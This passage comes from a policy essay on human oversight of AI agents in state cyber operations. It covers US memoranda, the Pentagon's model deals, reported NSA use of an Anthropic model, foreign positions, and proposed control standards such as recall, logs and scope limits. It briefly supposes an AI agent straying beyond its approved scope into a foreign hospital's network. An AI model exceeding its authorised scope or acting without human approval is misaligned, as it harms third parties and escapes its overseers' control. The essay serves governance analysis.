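The same memorandum cancelled its Biden-era predecessor and the guidance attached to it. That guidance had required extra safeguards for "high-impact" uses of AI, including one very close to AI-controlled malware: malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight in ways that risk unintended operation. It was one of the few public American rules to address the subject directly.

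Military doctrine also seems to be moving towards less human approval. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes unpublished targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The guidance describes future systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. It isn't specific to cyber operations, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. NSPM-13, the 2018 memorandum on who may approve military cyber operations, is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether it requires approvals that the public documents don't.

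### Commercial models in government hands

The Pentagon has meanwhile been obtaining stronger models. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* reports that in May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, to make their models available on classified systems. Their availability there doesn't show that anyone uses them for hacking, or how closely people supervise them.

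Public information about contracts suggests that companies set few limits on the use of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. If no law requires a person to approve an agent's actions in a cyber operation, running the agent unsupervised can be a lawful use.

Anthropic refused such terms. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked one version of the label in March, but an appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon's blacklist stand in April. The published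 accounts of the dispute don't mention a demand about human control of hacking.

Even so, the NSA is reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* cites a Financial Times report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt the model. A person close to the arrangement told the newspaper that Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

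Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* covered the same news without independently confirming it. Even if the report is right, it doesn't establish that the model has taken part in a live operation. "Using Mythos for offensive operations" could mean only that the model finds flaws for people to exploit later, without running command and control itself.

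NSPM-11 also weakens a check on states that rent their AI models, which is the provider's ability to cut off access. It directs agencies to ensure that no provider can disable an AI system their missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The government has a good reason, since a provider that switched off a model during a war could get soldiers killed. But a provider that saw an American AI agent inside a foreign hospital's network could not cut it off without the government's approval.

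### Private companies on government missions

The most detailed public American rules on the approval and scope of cyber operations come from a programme against foreign criminal groups. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) lets vetted American companies spy on and disrupt these groups under federal control. Trump issued the memorandum behind the programme on 12 August, according to IST's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026).

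Two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, review every proposed operation and must give written approval before a company acts. They can't approve operations that are likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law. A company that finds it has gone beyond the approved limits must stop, limit what it keeps from the unapproved activity, and notify the government immediately. It may also have to post a bond of at least $1 million, compared with the nearly $1 billion that NotPetya cost three of its victims combined. The company loses the bond if it breaks its contract.

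These rules are close to what A's lawyer would want, with named officials, a written scope and a duty to stop. But the memorandum doesn't mention AI, and one approval could cover a single login or an agent's 5,000 actions. The duty to stop begins only when the company discovers that it has gone beyond the scope, so a company that doesn't monitor its agent closely might not find out for days. The memorandum's examples of going too far all concern Americans and computers in the United States, although its general wording would cover a hospital abroad.

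Officials are to assume that a criminal group is not part of a foreign government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Because some proxy groups exist to hide a government's involvement, a company could attack a state's operation while believing it was fighting fraud. The United States could hardly deny responsibility for such an attack, since the memorandum describes the companies as acting on the government's behalf and under its supervision, which is close to the wording of Article 8.

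CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* objects that the memo omits details that will determine whether the programme succeeds. The memo left many of them to operating procedures that were due within 60 days, and the rules for choosing targets must follow a classified annex. The public may never see how the directors would judge a proposal to use an agent.

### Britain, China, Russia and the United Nations

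Britain's published policy is broader than the American directive but no more specific about hacking. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the British requirement for "appropriate human oversight" and the phrase "meaningful human control" from a related document. The appropriate oversight depends on the context, so a commander could satisfy the policy by approving each action or by setting limits in advance.

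Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 normally requires both a minister and a judicial commissioner to approve a targeted warrant for the intelligence services to interfere with equipment, for example by hacking a computer. The Act doesn't require such a warrant for every operation abroad, and one warrant can cover many actions. Britain's National Cyber Force, which runs offensive cyber operations, said in 2023 that its work should be accountable, precise and calibrated. It has not published the procedures its operators would use to hold an AI agent to those standards.

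China supports human control of weapons in general terms, but its proposed ban is narrow. In a 2022 paper to UN talks on autonomous weapons, it described unacceptable systems as lethal, free of human control throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate in effect and able to evolve by themselves. That description would not cover an AI agent used for espionage, which is not lethal, or any agent that can be switched off. On hacking, China stresses each state's sovereignty over its own networks, which is hard to reconcile with the campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. China denies involvement and has published no rules for how its intelligence services supervise such operations.

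Russia has long campaigned for a binding UN agreement on information security because it regards existing law as inadequate for cyberspace. It opposes a new treaty on autonomous weapons, arguing that existing law is enough and that each state should decide for itself how to keep control of them. Both positions leave Russia's services free to set their own rules for AI agents, and those rules are secret.

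The UN talks are split in the same way, with one track on state behaviour in cyberspace and another on autonomous weapons. In July 2025, governments agreed to replace the series of temporary groups on cyberspace with a permanent forum. The weapons talks take place under a treaty on conventional arms. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that these talks have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, and delegates have mostly had physical weapons in mind. A cyber agent could fall outside the usual scope of both tracks, because the cyberspace talks don't usually deal with autonomy and the agent may not count as a weapon in the other talks.

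The UN cyber track has produced voluntary norms, which the General Assembly endorsed in 2015. Under one of them, states should not conduct unlawful cyber activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure". A state whose AI agent shuts down a hospital by mistake doesn't clearly violate this norm.

### Minimum standards and how to check them

Just Security proposes eight safeguards for any use of AI in the August programme. They include tests on realistic networks, certification by senior officials, live monitoring, a way to shut the system down and logs that nobody can alter. The proposal would also limit targets to those where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk, increase penalties for companies and require reports to Congress when an agent exceeds its scope.

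These demands are sensible, but certification covers the AI system, not each action it takes. A certified agent could still have entered the hospital with the contractor's password. Of the eight, the limits on targets and the shutdown mechanism would have protected the hospital most, but only if someone had turned the approved targets into a list that the framework enforced. A useful minimum would therefore include a named official for each operation, a fixed scope, a complete log and a tested way to recall the agent.

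The usual objection is that rivals won't follow such standards, so a state that adopts them will fall behind. Dotterrer and colleagues have this worry in mind, and want to close the "control deficit" without giving up the advantages of agents. The four standards would restrict operations to very different degrees. Naming an official and keeping a log would hardly slow an operation. A fixed scope would restrict it more, since it rules out unexpected routes such as the hotel's Wi-Fi company. Recall may require the agent to contact its operators regularly, and that traffic could expose it.

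Verification is a more serious obstacle. States can count each other's missile silos by satellite, but they can't tell that way whether an official read a proposal before approving it. If one state let another inspect its AI agent, the second state would learn which software flaws the agent exploits and could patch them.

| Standard | Closest public rule | What another state could check |
|---|---|---|
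| Named official for each operation | Written approval under the August memorandum | Almost nothing, unless the government shares the approval |
| Fixed scope | The same memorandum's duty to stop and notify | Where the agent went, but not what its order allowed |
| Complete log | Just Security's proposal | Only what the attacker chooses to hand over |
| Recall | NSPM-11's requirement for controllable AI | Whether visible activity stopped, but not whether hidden implants remain |

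A could make its log somewhat more credible to B by computing a short digital fingerprint of it each day and depositing the fingerprint with a neutral country, while keeping the log itself secret. If A later wanted to show B the relevant pages after an accident, B could recompute the fingerprint and confirm that nobody had altered them since the deposit. B still couldn't tell whether A had recorded everything.

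For now, the people best able to check whether the four standards are met work for the government that runs the agent, or for its legislature and courts. An inspector with the right clearance could compare an order with the log and count how many proposals an official rejected. Foreign governments would have to trust that these inspections happen, which rivals mostly won't do.

States could more easily check a rule about results. Suppose they agreed to keep their agents out of hospitals, and counted even an unintentional intrusion as a breach. D could then show a breach by finding A's agent in a hospital, without knowing who in A had approved what. D would still have to prove that the agent was A's, but it has that problem with every cyber operation. The rule would also give A a reason to adopt the internal controls, since "nobody approved it" would no longer be an excuse.
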